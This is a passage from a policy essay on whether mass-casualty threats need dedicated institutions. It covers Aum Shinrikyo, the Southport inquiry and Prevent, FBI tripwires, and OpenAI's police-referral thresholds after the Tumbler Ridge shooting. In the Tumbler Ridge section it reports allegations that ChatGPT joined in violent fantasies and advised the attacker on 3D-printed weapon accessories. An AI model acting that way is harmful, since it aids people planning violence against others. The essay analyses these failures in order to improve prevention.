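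The argument depends mainly on the numerator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra hour on fraud is worth $100 to the public, an extra hour on rare threats is worth $160, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, and the measure is free of error. The best reward for an hour of fraud work is then $20, because a higher one would draw too much effort away from rare threats. If the hour on rare threats were worth more than $200, the chief should penalise fraud work.

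One remedy is to weaken the reward, and the other is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers should give one all the hardest-to-measure tasks and the other the easiest. The second worker can then have strong rewards, because he has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. The first gets weaker rewards and a lighter load. They also find that when rewards have to be weak, employers should restrict what else the worker may do, and they offer this as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies. A unit for rare threats would need a similar rule to keep its staff from drifting into ordinary cases that end in arrests.

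The result about splitting jobs rests on strong assumptions: the employer can group many small tasks in any way, the errors in measuring them are unrelated, effort moves freely between tasks, and nobody rotates between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that the model "caricatures" how employers construct jobs, and that the need to even out workloads could reverse some of its conclusions. Their supporting evidence comes from business. For example, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where it was hard to measure each person's sales.

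The model also contains the best objection to separation. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one. Splitting the jobs would lose that benefit. With a ratio of minus one half in the example above, the best reward for fraud work rises from $20 to $180. One task can easily help the other in policing, since a detective who searches a building for a kidnap victim may also find the chemicals.

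A police chief could also scrap the targets for solved frauds and leave the organisation as it is. That would be cheaper, but a million fraud victims a year would still ask for help, while an attack that has not happened has no victims to ask. I expect the fraud calls would crowd out work on preventing rare attacks, even in a force that pays everyone a flat salary. That is the better argument for reserving some staff.

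### Experts and chokepoints

Scarce expertise is a weaker reason for a separate institution than it seems, because specialists can work on call, as American weapons scientists do. Secrecy makes these specialists harder to share and cuts them off from the police officers most likely to notice something odd.

A chokepoint, such as export licensing, is a stronger reason for a separate track. Officials who license sensitive exports make decisions all year, so they have a record to review and a chance to catch an attacker early. But many dangerous ingredients have thousands of honest buyers, and an export licence does not stop a purchase made within the country. Licensing also does not require a new agency, since a trade ministry can do it with a few technical advisers.

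A planner should therefore separate only the part of the work that has the problem. A shortage of chemists calls for a shared laboratory, and a chokepoint calls for a licensing office. If everyday cases crowd out work on the threat, the planner should set aside a few investigators who can't be reassigned to fraud.

### What the Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack of 20 March 1995, is a hard test here because ordinary police had collected a great deal of evidence against it beforehand. By 1989, parents of recruits were complaining to the police about kidnapping and assault, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In November 1989, cult members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the cult's opponents, and his wife and baby son.

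There was an Aum badge in the family's home, and a cult follower tipped off the police, but the police found the bodies only after the Tokyo attack. In June 1993, about 100 people in a Tokyo ward complained of foul fumes from a building linked to the cult. Members later said they had been releasing anthrax. Takashi Kakimi, who took charge of criminal affairs at the National Police Agency that September, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then consider the group dangerous.

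On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members parked a converted truck in Matsumoto and sprayed sarin towards a dormitory where three judges were staying. The judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. Eight people died. An officer testified at a trial that the local police suspected poison gas but started their investigation without gas masks (The Japan Times, 1998).

The detectives then made good progress. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's Deadly Attack on the Tokyo Subway Have Been Averted?*, recounts how police in Nagano, the prefecture that includes Matsumoto, traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies within about a month. In October a Nagano detective disguised as a hiker took soil from around the cult's compound in Yamanashi, another prefecture. On 16 November the national police laboratory reported that the soil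 contained a breakdown product of sarin.

The police now had four months. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) gives Kakimi's account of how they used that time. Within nine days, his bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's premises with 600 investigators. The legal grounds would be ordinary crimes, first the confinement of a former nurse in Yamanashi and then that of an innkeeper in distant Miyazaki. On 15 December the heads of the police met for an hour and decided that a search was premature.

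In late February, police decided to search the cult's premises in early March with about 3,000 investigators. Tokyo's police had the people and equipment for such a search, but they joined only after the cult abducted a man in the capital on 28 February. They wanted to search the Tokyo premises early, while the national agency wanted to search everywhere at once. Senior officers were still arguing about the arrangements on 19 March. The cult attacked on the day Kakimi had intended to set the date of the search, which would probably have been 22 March.

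Divided jurisdiction explains part of the delay. The gas victims were in Nagano, the compound was in Yamanashi, and the strongest police force was in Tokyo. The security services' remit explains why no one else stepped in. Japan already had a dedicated track for political violence, according to Hughes (1998) in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism*. The Public Security Investigation Agency (PSIA) had 1,768 staff in 1995, and police forces had up to 10,000 security officers of their own.

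The PSIA had spent four decades watching the Communist Party and other radicals, although the party had given up violent revolution in 1955. Official policy put religious groups outside the agency's remit. Some Japanese journalists believed the security police had informers in the cult, but others doubted it, and Hughes does not settle the matter.

### Whether a dedicated unit would have done better

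A unit responsible for mass-casualty weapons, whoever might use them, would have had a reason to connect the purchases, the soil sample and the deaths in Matsumoto. It would also have treated the sarin as the main case instead of waiting for proof that the cult had locked up a nurse. Kakimi now thinks the police could have searched on suspicion of sarin alone.

But the men who met on 15 December already had the soil result, so a unit that only gathered facts would have told them little. Kobayashi (2025), in *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack*, blames the police leadership for never clearly telling its intelligence department what to find out, and considers this a bigger problem than collection or analysis. A dedicated unit is one way to make such an instruction permanent, although an order from the commissioner would have been quicker. Kobayashi also suggests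 that the absence of a comparable attack since Japan's reforms may support his view, but attacks on this scale were so rare beforehand that three decades without one are weak evidence.

The unit would also have needed legal grounds and many officers. Japan did not specifically outlaw making and possessing sarin until after the Tokyo attack, and a small team of specialists could not have searched the cult's premises without the ordinary police.

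An earlier search might have provoked an earlier attack. Japan's Ministry of Justice explains in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered the release of sarin to head off a raid, after weeks of press reports about the investigation. Police would have had to keep any plan for a search secret. But police attention may already have saved lives. In July 1994 officers went to the compound because of a strange smell, and left when the cult refused to let them in. This apparently frightened the cult into dismantling the truck it had used in Matsumoto. In Tokyo its members had to puncture plastic bags with umbrellas, a much less effective way to spread the gas, according to the Senate staff.

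One can also argue that Japan needed only normal policing. The journalist David Kaplan told Schreiber that the police had failed to follow up complaints of fraud, intimidation, kidnapping and murder. A Nippon.com review of Kakimi's memoir, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, suggests that a determined investigation of the Sakamoto case might have stopped the later killings. This argument seems right about the early years, when the cult looked like a violent racket that any competent force could have pursued.

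By the autumn of 1994 the problem was different. Several police forces held parts of a case far more serious than the crimes they usually handled, and no one was responsible for insisting that it was more serious. A few officials with access to every force's files and to the commissioner might have brought the search forward by weeks, with little disruption to the ordinary investigation.

Japan's police later created dedicated units for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, the first two in 2000. The Japan Times (2004) reported that eight prefectures had such units, equipped with decontaminants and special vehicles. These units would have protected the officers who walked into Matsumoto without masks, but they would not have changed the decision in December.

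### Preparing for every hazard at once

An all-hazards approach means building general capacities that serve many kinds of emergency, rather than a separate programme for each threat. A hospital that can take in hundreds of patients at short notice is useful after a train crash, a chemical leak or a gas attack. Its staff also get practice from real emergencies, unlike a counter-terrorism unit waiting for an attack.

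The approach also helps if a government plans for the wrong enemy, as Japan's PSIA did when it kept watching communists. Ambulance crews and toxicologists are useful whoever made the poison. Some of the help in Tokyo came from people with wider duties, including the fire department's hazardous-materials specialists and soldiers trained for chemical warfare, who decontaminated the underground.

General capacity still needs some special preparation. Subway staff and emergency workers were among the first to reach the passengers in the Tokyo attack, and the sarin quickly poisoned them too. They needed protective equipment and a way to recognise nerve gas, which a training programme can provide without a new institution.

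The all-hazards approach is much less convincing for prevention. More hospital beds would not have helped anyone discover the cult's chemical purchases, and an emergency manager has no power to refuse an export licence. It makes sense for all-hazards services to handle most of the response and for specialists to concentrate on finding and stopping the attacker. Biological attacks are an exception, because even the response may depend on a vaccine or drug that no ordinary emergency requires.

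### Nightmares and weapons in use

Some specialists in these weapons think the discussion gives too much weight to imagined attacks. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that hypothetical scenarios, most recently about biological weapons made with AI, dominate the headlines while Russia is using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. They describe a cycle in the United States. After 2001, people from neighbouring fields filled the debate with untested scenarios about terrorists. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no such weapons, policymakers lost interest, and the government then had to improvise when Syria used chemical weapons.

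*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after the Tokyo attack several public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. If such attacks came once a decade on average, the probability of 25 years without one would have been only 7 per cent. If they came once in 200 years, it would have been about 88 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against the predictions made after Tokyo, but almost none against the one-in-200-years forecast in the fraud example, which was still enough to make the expected loss very large.

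An agency dedicated to a threat has its own reasons to exaggerate it. After the Cold War, the PSIA faced staff cuts and doubts about its purpose. After Aum attacked, the agency tried to have the cult dissolved under a 1952 anti-subversion law that no one had ever applied in full. Hughes interprets this as partly an attempt to secure the agency's own survival. An independent commission rejected the request in February 1997 because it found too little evidence that the cult could carry out further attacks.

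It is still debatable how dangerous Aum was. Schneier's *The Japanese Response to Terrorism* (2013) presents the case that the cult did remarkably little harm for its potential, killing several dozen people in all, and never threatened the existence of the state. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died in Tokyo if the cult had made better sarin and spread it properly. These views can both be true, since the cult had trained scientists and a fortune that estimates put at between $200 million and $1 billion, yet its biological attacks failed. Planners should treat those failures as evidence that such attacks are hard, but should not assume that the next group will make the same mistakes.

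The main reply to Arnold and Mauroni is that a new kind of attack has no track record. Senator Sam Nunn argued in 1995 that groups willing to do the unthinkable could now also obtain the means (*U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*, Los Angeles Times). A planner who studied only the weapons terrorists were using in 1993 would have prepared for guns and bombs. But by July 1994 sarin had been used as a weapon in Japan, so a planner who followed Arnold and Mauroni's advice to watch current events would have had more than eight months to prepare before the Tokyo subway attack in March 1995.

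Arnold and Mauroni regret that Washington has cut trained staff, ended an annual report on counterproliferation programmes in 2013, closed a Pentagon advisory committee in 2019, and let a yearly conference of technical and policy staff lapse after 2023. They want better use of data on current weapons trends and clearer arrangements for working with companies and researchers. A dedicated unit could follow that advice by spending most of its time on real thefts, attempted purchases and small attacks. Its staff would then have evidence to learn from during the long periods when nothing worse happens.

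## Drawing the boundary and naming who owns the risk

A government that sets up a mass-casualty track has to write down which cases belong in it. It can define them by weapon, motive, expected number of victims, or the type of person or group involved, but each definition misses some dangerous people.

### Four ways to define a case

A definition by weapon is the easiest to apply, because a chemist or a customs officer only has to examine an object. It misses anyone who plans a massacre with knives or a lorry, and it includes small cases, such as the North Carolina man who wanted radioactive material for a contract killing. It also can't be applied until somebody has seen the weapon or the purchase.

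Counter-terrorism agencies usually define their cases by motive. This helps investigators because people who share a cause often share recruiters, suppliers and propaganda, so one suspect can lead to others. But the definition excludes a killer with no cause and a group whose cause is not on the official list, as happened with Aum Shinrikyo in Japan.

Expected scale matches the track's purpose most closely, but officials have to forecast the number of victims from fragments of a plan, if there is one. They may overestimate the danger from a boastful teenager who threatens to kill hundreds and underestimate a serious attacker who mentions only one person he hates.

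The last definition lists types of actor. In England and Wales, agencies jointly manage dangerous offenders through the Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA), which cover four categories: registered sexual offenders, violent offenders sentenced to at least 12 months in custody, other dangerous offenders with a relevant caution or conviction, and terrorist offenders or people who pose a terrorist risk. Officials can check most of these criteria against a criminal record, so the arrangements don't cover most people who have not yet committed a crime.

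### Three referrals to Prevent

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a kitchen knife killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, at a children's dance club in Southport, in north-west England. He wounded eight other children and two adults. He had also produced ricin, a poison from castor beans. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), published on 13 April, sets out what went wrong. Sir Adrian Fulford, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, refers to the attacker only as AR.

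Teachers had referred AR three times to Prevent, the UK programme that aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. A referral passes a case to an institution better placed to act on it, and anyone can make one to Prevent. Counter-terrorism police check the person against their records, a case officer assesses the case, and a supervisor approves a decision to close it or gather more information. Cases that get through go to a Channel panel, a meeting where several agencies agree on support such as mentoring. In *Lessons for Prevent*, his review as the programme's interim commissioner, Anderson (2025) reports that police found 87 per cent of the people referred in 2023–24 unsuitable for Channel consideration.

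The Acorns School, a unit for pupils outside mainstream education, made the first referral on 5 December 2019, when AR was 13. His previous school had expelled him for carrying a knife. At Acorns he had looked up American school shootings during a lesson and asked for a picture of a severed head. Six days after the referral he went back to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for a boy he believed had bullied him. Staff chased him, and he attacked another pupil with the stick.

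On 17 December, a Prevent officer attended a meeting about the attack. According to the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), the police told the meeting that AR had meant to finish his victim off with the knife. When two officers visited him in January, he told them the school had taken his searches out of context. Prevent closed the case on 31 January 2020. The case officer considered AR extremely vulnerable, but saw no terrorism or extremism concern and noted that other agencies were already supporting him.

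The second referral, in February 2021, concerned Instagram posts that praised Muammar Gaddafi's regime in Libya. The officer found no extremist ideology in them. The third, that April, followed a lesson in which AR had apparently looked up a London bombing, and his discussions of the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The officer assessed each case from the referral alone, and Prevent closed both within about two weeks.

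The lack of a clear motive kept AR out, but Prevent's written guidance covered more cases than these decisions suggest. In June 2019 the officials in charge of the programme had sent its coordinators a letter about "mixed, unclear and unstable" ideologies. Their examples included people obsessed with massacre who had no particular target group, as in school shootings. The Home Office's reviewer found that the officers had largely followed procedure and met their deadlines, but that AR should have gone to Channel. The officers had acknowledged the earlier referrals each time without properly assessing all three together.

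A Channel panel might not have been enough. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, had reached Channel after his school referred him in 2014. He hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and the further meetings the police had commissioned never took place.

### The knife on the bus

AR, by then 15, went missing on 17 March 2022, the day of a visit to his next school. Police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone to get his social media accounts deleted, and he mentioned making poison.

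The two probationary constables who dealt with AR knew very little about his history. They took him home, and the force soon closed its investigation on the grounds that his mental health explained his conduct. Two months earlier he had ordered castor beans online, and the previous summer he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual. Fulford concludes that agencies with even a remotely adequate understanding of his past would have arrested him that day. Police would then very probably have searched the house and learned about the beans and the manual.

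The next day, one of the constables sent a high-risk warning to Lancashire County Council's safeguarding hub. The hub's staff tried to reach AR's mother, got no answer and closed the case. A mental health worker saw AR and recorded no current risk. The council's family support team had closed its own file three days before the incident.

None of the four definitions would have reliably caught him on the facts that officials had at the time:

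| Definition | After the school attack, December 2019 | After the bus incident, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Outside: a hockey stick and a kitchen knife | Inside, but only if police had found the castor beans |
| Motive | Unclear: an interest in massacres but no known cause | Unclear: a complaint about social media accounts |
| Expected scale | Unclear: one intended victim, or three by a relative's account | Unclear: one unnamed victim, and talk of poison |
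| Type of actor | Outside: no conviction yet | Possible: convictions in 2020, but MAPPA was unlikely to take a child |

### Nobody's case

Three frameworks could have brought the agencies together, but none covered the danger AR posed. Prevent was for people who might be drawn into terrorism. Child protection, led by the council's social workers, was for children at risk of harm. Early Help, the council's service for families with less serious problems, mostly worked on parenting and relationships to keep cases from reaching child protection.

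Fulford thinks Prevent was the most likely of the three to have worked, but none was well suited to a child who endangered other people. On 6 January 2020, less than four weeks after the school attack, the agencies met again and agreed that neither AR nor his brother was at risk of serious harm. The social workers were to close the case once they had finished their assessment.

Each agency could also point to another as responsible. A Lancashire police team regarded Prevent as the lead agency from the referral onward, while Prevent closed the case partly because others were looking after AR. At a meeting in January 2020, someone remarked that the school was left "holding the baby". That March, a forensic mental health service closed its file without a structured assessment of the danger to other people.

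No single institution was the "risk owner" for AR, responsible for making sure that the risk was assessed and acted on. Fulford calls this failure the most important conclusion of the inquiry's first phase. He describes a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments, closures and hand-offs. Even at the hearings, no agency would accept that it had held the lead role.

The one partial exception was the youth justice service, which accepted that it had been responsible for assessing AR's risk during the ten-month court order he received for the school attack. But even a diligent agency that owns a risk can misjudge it if it lacks important information. The service rated his risk of serious harm as medium in March 2020 and low that December. Its staff do not appear to have known about his statements that he had intended to use the knives.

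Fulford also blames poor information sharing, agencies that excused AR's violence because of his autism, and a lack of curiosity about what he did online. He severely criticises the parents, who learned in the week before the attack that their son was collecting weapons and told no one. He writes that the attack would not have happened if they had reported it. He also thinks it highly likely that proper arrangements and reasonable resources from December 2019 would have prevented it. Such judgements are easier in hindsight, but this one does not depend on a subtle clue, because AR had told several people that he wanted to kill.

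### What the government has changed

The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (July 2026) agrees with all 67 of Fulford's recommendations. Ten of them are questions for the inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027. The largest question is which single agency or structure should record and coordinate work on children and young people who present a high risk of serious harm. Fulford suggests three forms: an existing agency with a formal lead role, a multi-agency structure similar to MAPPA, or a new agency. Any of them could be part of Prevent or separate from it.

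The Home Secretary has set up a taskforce on extreme violence without an ideology, made up of policy, operational and analytical staff. It will examine how agencies decide who owns a risk, particularly when a case moves between them, and develop options for a more coherent system. The government has not said that the taskforce will manage individual cases, so it does not fill the gap that Fulford found. Ministers also intend to create a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack.

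The changes to Prevent are more concrete. Police now need a senior officer's approval to close a repeat referral. New published principles make clear that people can make and accept referrals even when there is no identifiable ideology.

Fulford also wants counter-terrorism police to notify the referrer, local police and other relevant agencies when they close a referral, and to give feedback, unless there are strong reasons not to. The Home Office has run a pilot on below-threshold cases, which are worrying but do not meet a specialist track's entry criteria, so the track turns them away. It planned to set national minimum requirements for closure notices in guidance due in autumn 2026, while the police examined the legal implications.

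Sending a notice is better than sending nothing, but it does not oblige the recipient to act. In February 2021, the youth justice service and the family support team both received a copy of the second referral, and neither acted on it.

### The argument over the lesson

The second phase formally began on 8 July 2026 (Landmark Chambers, *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins*, 2026). Evidence that autumn showed how hard the present boundary is to use. The inquiry heard that councils need guidance so that they do not have to decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist (Merrick, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*, 2026). A week later, on 27 October, Kate Dixon of the Department for Education said that Prevent was "not working" for schools. She wants the government to expand it to cover children who are fixated on extreme violence but have no ideology (Lucas,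 *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*, 2026).

Others would prefer a new track for non-ideological violence. Fulford himself points out that Prevent's legal remit does not cover every kind of danger to other people. With a separate track, a teacher would not have to present a violent boy as a possible terrorist to get help, and its staff would not be looking for an ideology.

But a new track would also create a new boundary. AR had searched for school shootings, called the Manchester Arena bombing a "good battle" (he said he was speaking from the attacker's viewpoint), and downloaded an al-Qaeda manual. Two specialist units could each have had good reasons to refer him to the other.

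Anderson would keep people who are fascinated by violence within Prevent. In the longer term, he would place the programme inside a broader violence prevention system with a "big front door". Teachers and doctors would bring any worry about violence to the same place, and specialists there would decide what help the person needed. This seems the best answer to the boundary problem, although it would require many well-trained specialists.

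The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, wants referrals of children to Prevent to go first through local safeguarding teams. At least 65 per cent of child referrals from schools and colleges were sent back to an education setting, according to her report *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026). Her plan would keep many of those children away from counter-terrorism police.

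A commission at the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law has raised related worries and wants ministers to reconsider the legal duty on public bodies to take part in Prevent. FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over reporting of referrals in colleges* describes its findings.

The Southport case raises a problem for the Commissioner's plan, because Lancashire's safeguarding hub received several warnings about AR and sent them to family support or closed them. Local teams would first have to accept that dealing with danger to others is part of their job. The Department for Education has consulted on writing this into its child protection guidance, with changes due by spring 2027.

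Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, disputes that any structure was missing. Its *Prevent Learning Review* points out that police referred AR to a Vulnerability Support Hub the day after his first Prevent referral. Health staff at these hubs advise counter-terrorism officers, and the group infers that the officers stayed involved with him.

The 2019 letter on unclear ideologies supports a milder version of this criticism. Officers could already treat an obsession with massacre as their responsibility, so poor judgement explains the first closure better than a gap in the rules does. Their judgement cannot explain what happened in March 2022, when Prevent had no open case and ordinary police, council and health staff made the decisions.

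### Rules for entry and exit

A planner does not have to wait for this argument to end, since some rules would help under any of the designs. Counter-terrorism police already accept the principle behind them: a statement in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack Prevent Learning Review published* calls for cases to have "a clear home". Three rules would go a long way towards that:

1. Admit a case on any one of several grounds. Evidence that someone intends to kill several people should be enough, whatever the motive. So should an attempt to obtain a CBRN weapon, however few the intended victims. The referral threshold, the written standard a case must meet before anyone passes it on, should use facts that a teacher or constable can observe, such as a weapon, a stated wish to kill or an interest in past massacres. It should be loose at first and tighten later, as the Home Office found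 in its own review of Prevent's thresholds. A repeat referral should reopen the whole file.

2. Give every below-threshold case a default owner. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a unit receives 10,000 referrals and turns away 87 per cent of them. If it is right about 99.9 per cent of the people it turns away, about nine dangerous people still leave its books. The default owner might be the council for a child and the local police for an adult. It must be able to obtain records from the other agencies and call them to a meeting. A school should not have the role, since it cannot search a house or order a forensic assessment.

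3. Close no case without a named recipient. The person closing it should find a particular official who accepts it in writing, and should remain responsible until then. If everyone refuses, a senior official should assign the case within a fixed time. If the evidence shows that the worry was groundless, the default owner can record the reasons and end the matter.

Under the third rule, the Prevent officer who closed AR's first referral would have had to find someone at the council or the youth justice service to sign for it. That person would have had to find someone else to sign for it when AR's court order ended in January 2021.

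Signing could become a formality. Lancashire's police repeatedly treated their work as finished once they had sent a form to the safeguarding hub, and did not routinely hear what happened next. The recipient should therefore write down what they will do and by what date, and the sender should check on that date whether they have done it.

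## Passing cases from everyday institutions to the dedicated track

The specialists who handle mass-casualty threats are seldom the first to see one. More often, a supplier receives an odd order or a chatbot company's software flags a violent conversation, and someone there has to decide whether to tell the authorities. The specialists never hear about some real threats if the rule for reporting is too strict, but a rule that is too loose leaves them searching for the few real cases among thousands of innocent ones.

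### The FBI's tripwires

The FBI's weapons of mass destruction coordinators, who work in all 56 field offices, build early-warning contacts outside the bureau, known as tripwires. They teach suppliers, laboratories, public health officials, local police and emergency crews what to look for and when to call the FBI. Reporting is voluntary, and the FBI's *Community Outreach Program for Manufacturers and Suppliers* asks sellers of chemical and biological materials to help spot suspicious purchases and inquiries.

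A sales clerk is well placed to screen orders first. She sees ordinary orders all day, so she notices when a new customer wants a drum of something that laboratories buy by the bottle, or cannot say what it is for. An FBI agent might see nothing odd in the same invoice.

The FBI's WMD coordinators have a very long list of people worth visiting. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Weapons of Mass Destruction Coordinator Program* (2009), the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General gave beauty salons, farms and prisons, as well as nuclear and chemical plants, as examples of places that could matter to a coordinator. The work ranged from "meet and greets" at hardware stores to security reviews at small airfields. Field offices at first treated the job as a sideline, but in April 2008 headquarters asked them to make it full-time because of the workload.

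It is hard to say how many plots the tripwires have exposed. In October 2007 the FBI was investigating nearly 1,000 cases involving weapons of mass destruction, but that figure included threats and hoaxes, and the bureau has complained that hoaxes divert police from real threats. ScienceBlog's *Identifying the Vulnerabilities* (2016), which marks the tenth anniversary of the FBI's directorate for these weapons, mentions "hundreds of cases" over five years. Neither figure shows how many cases began with a supplier's call.

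There is better evidence about what the FBI did with information it received, and it is discouraging. The Office of the Inspector General found that 30 of the 56 field divisions had issued no intelligence reports on these weapons in the period covered by a June 2008 review, and only nine had issued five or more. Only 21 had named an analyst to work with the coordinator. Some intelligence supervisors were reluctant to assign one because they feared their analysts would end up scanning documents. When headquarters asked for each division's ten biggest threats, some coordinators had to ask colleagues elsewhere for suggestions.

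Referral inside the bureau was also weak. An agent on an unrelated case might come across a link to a chemical or biological weapon, but the FBI had no standard procedure to ensure the coordinator heard about it. These findings are 17 years old, and the FBI had begun to fix several of the problems before the auditors finished. They are still a useful warning to anyone designing a referral scheme, because asking thousands of people to call is much easier than employing enough analysts to make sense of the calls.

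### From a signal to feedback

A complete referral has six steps: a signal, a first filter, a human review, a decision against a written threshold, delivery to a named recipient, and feedback to the sender. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a good example of the early steps in its description of how the company behind ChatGPT handles possible violence.

The signal is something a user types, or a pattern that appears only over several conversations. Software filters first, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), AI models that reason about a conversation, and tools that recognise known harmful material. Trained staff then review the flagged material, along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case up for a closer look.

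OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the hard cases. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

A ban serves a different purpose from a referral. It stops someone from using the product, and the user can appeal it. It does not protect the people around a dangerous user, and it may remove the company's only way of seeing what that user is planning. Even so, OpenAI does not refer most of its bans for violence to anyone outside the company.

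The last two steps depend on the authorities. The sender needs the name of an office that will accept the case, since a general police inbox may treat a violent chat as one more online complaint. That office should later tell the sender what came of the case. A reply of "already known to us", "useful" or "groundless" would be enough, and need not reveal anything about an investigation. Without feedback, a company cannot learn which signals matter and will keep sending useless ones.

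### The account OpenAI banned

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, is the best-known test of such a threshold. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and some urged senior managers to do it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The managers decided against it, but OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's standard, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

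On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils, an educational assistant and herself. At least 25 people were wounded.

The attack came about eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means days or weeks, the managers were right that an attack was not imminent in June, which is a good reason to doubt the standard. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send a patrol car to an emergency call, but a poor one for attacks that take months to prepare, as chemical and biological attacks usually would. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were at work long before anyone could have called their attack on Tokyo imminent. A specialist unit wants to hear about such a plot while the attacker is still buying materials.

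It is less certain that a referral would have saved the victims. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California and alleges that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. By OpenAI's account, the police would have received violent scenarios but no credible plan for an imminent attack. They could still have visited the home, asked about guns and opened a file to which later warnings could be added, and even that would have achieved more than the ban.

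The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had released her name. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a Mother Jones investigation into her conversations during the months before the attack. The investigation alleges that the chatbot joined in graphic violent fantasies, advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and helped her troubleshoot a problem. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. As in Southport, several organisations each had only part of the case.

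The old threshold could miss a future killer, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case, but we can't determine from that case where the new one should be. That depends on how many other users wrote similar things in 2025 and never hurt anyone, a number OpenAI has not published.

### New rules, lawsuits and 200 referrals

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI after the shooting. On 26 February O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, to set out what it would do. OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so staff could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, method or time. Under these criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its software's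 thresholds.

O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, which apparently puts it before the shooting. She does not mention a review of accounts that staff had closed under the old rule. Any organisation that loosens its referral threshold should search the cases that fell below the old one, because some of them will now qualify. Such a search might have found Van Rootselaar's account before the shooting.

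OpenAI's rule included the word "imminent" in autumn 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI's April 2026 account keeps the word but adds that a user need not reveal the timing. Reviewers may find it hard to apply both parts of that rule. It would be simpler to send imminent threats to the emergency services and credible but distant ones to a unit that can follow them up.

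Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Several victims and families have sued. In September the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

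The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies and its dealings with the attacker. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Until that dispute ends, outsiders will have to judge the June decision mostly from the company's account and leaks.

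The first referral figure came out on 30 October. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give the countries, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these details.

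OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, after which he had to wear an electronic bracelet and was banned from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

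Both cases could be serious and still fall far short of a mass-casualty attack. Most of a platform's referrals will be like this, so sending them all to a counter-terrorism unit would give that unit a great deal of ordinary police work. Sometimes the best recipient is someone other than an official, such as a parent. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

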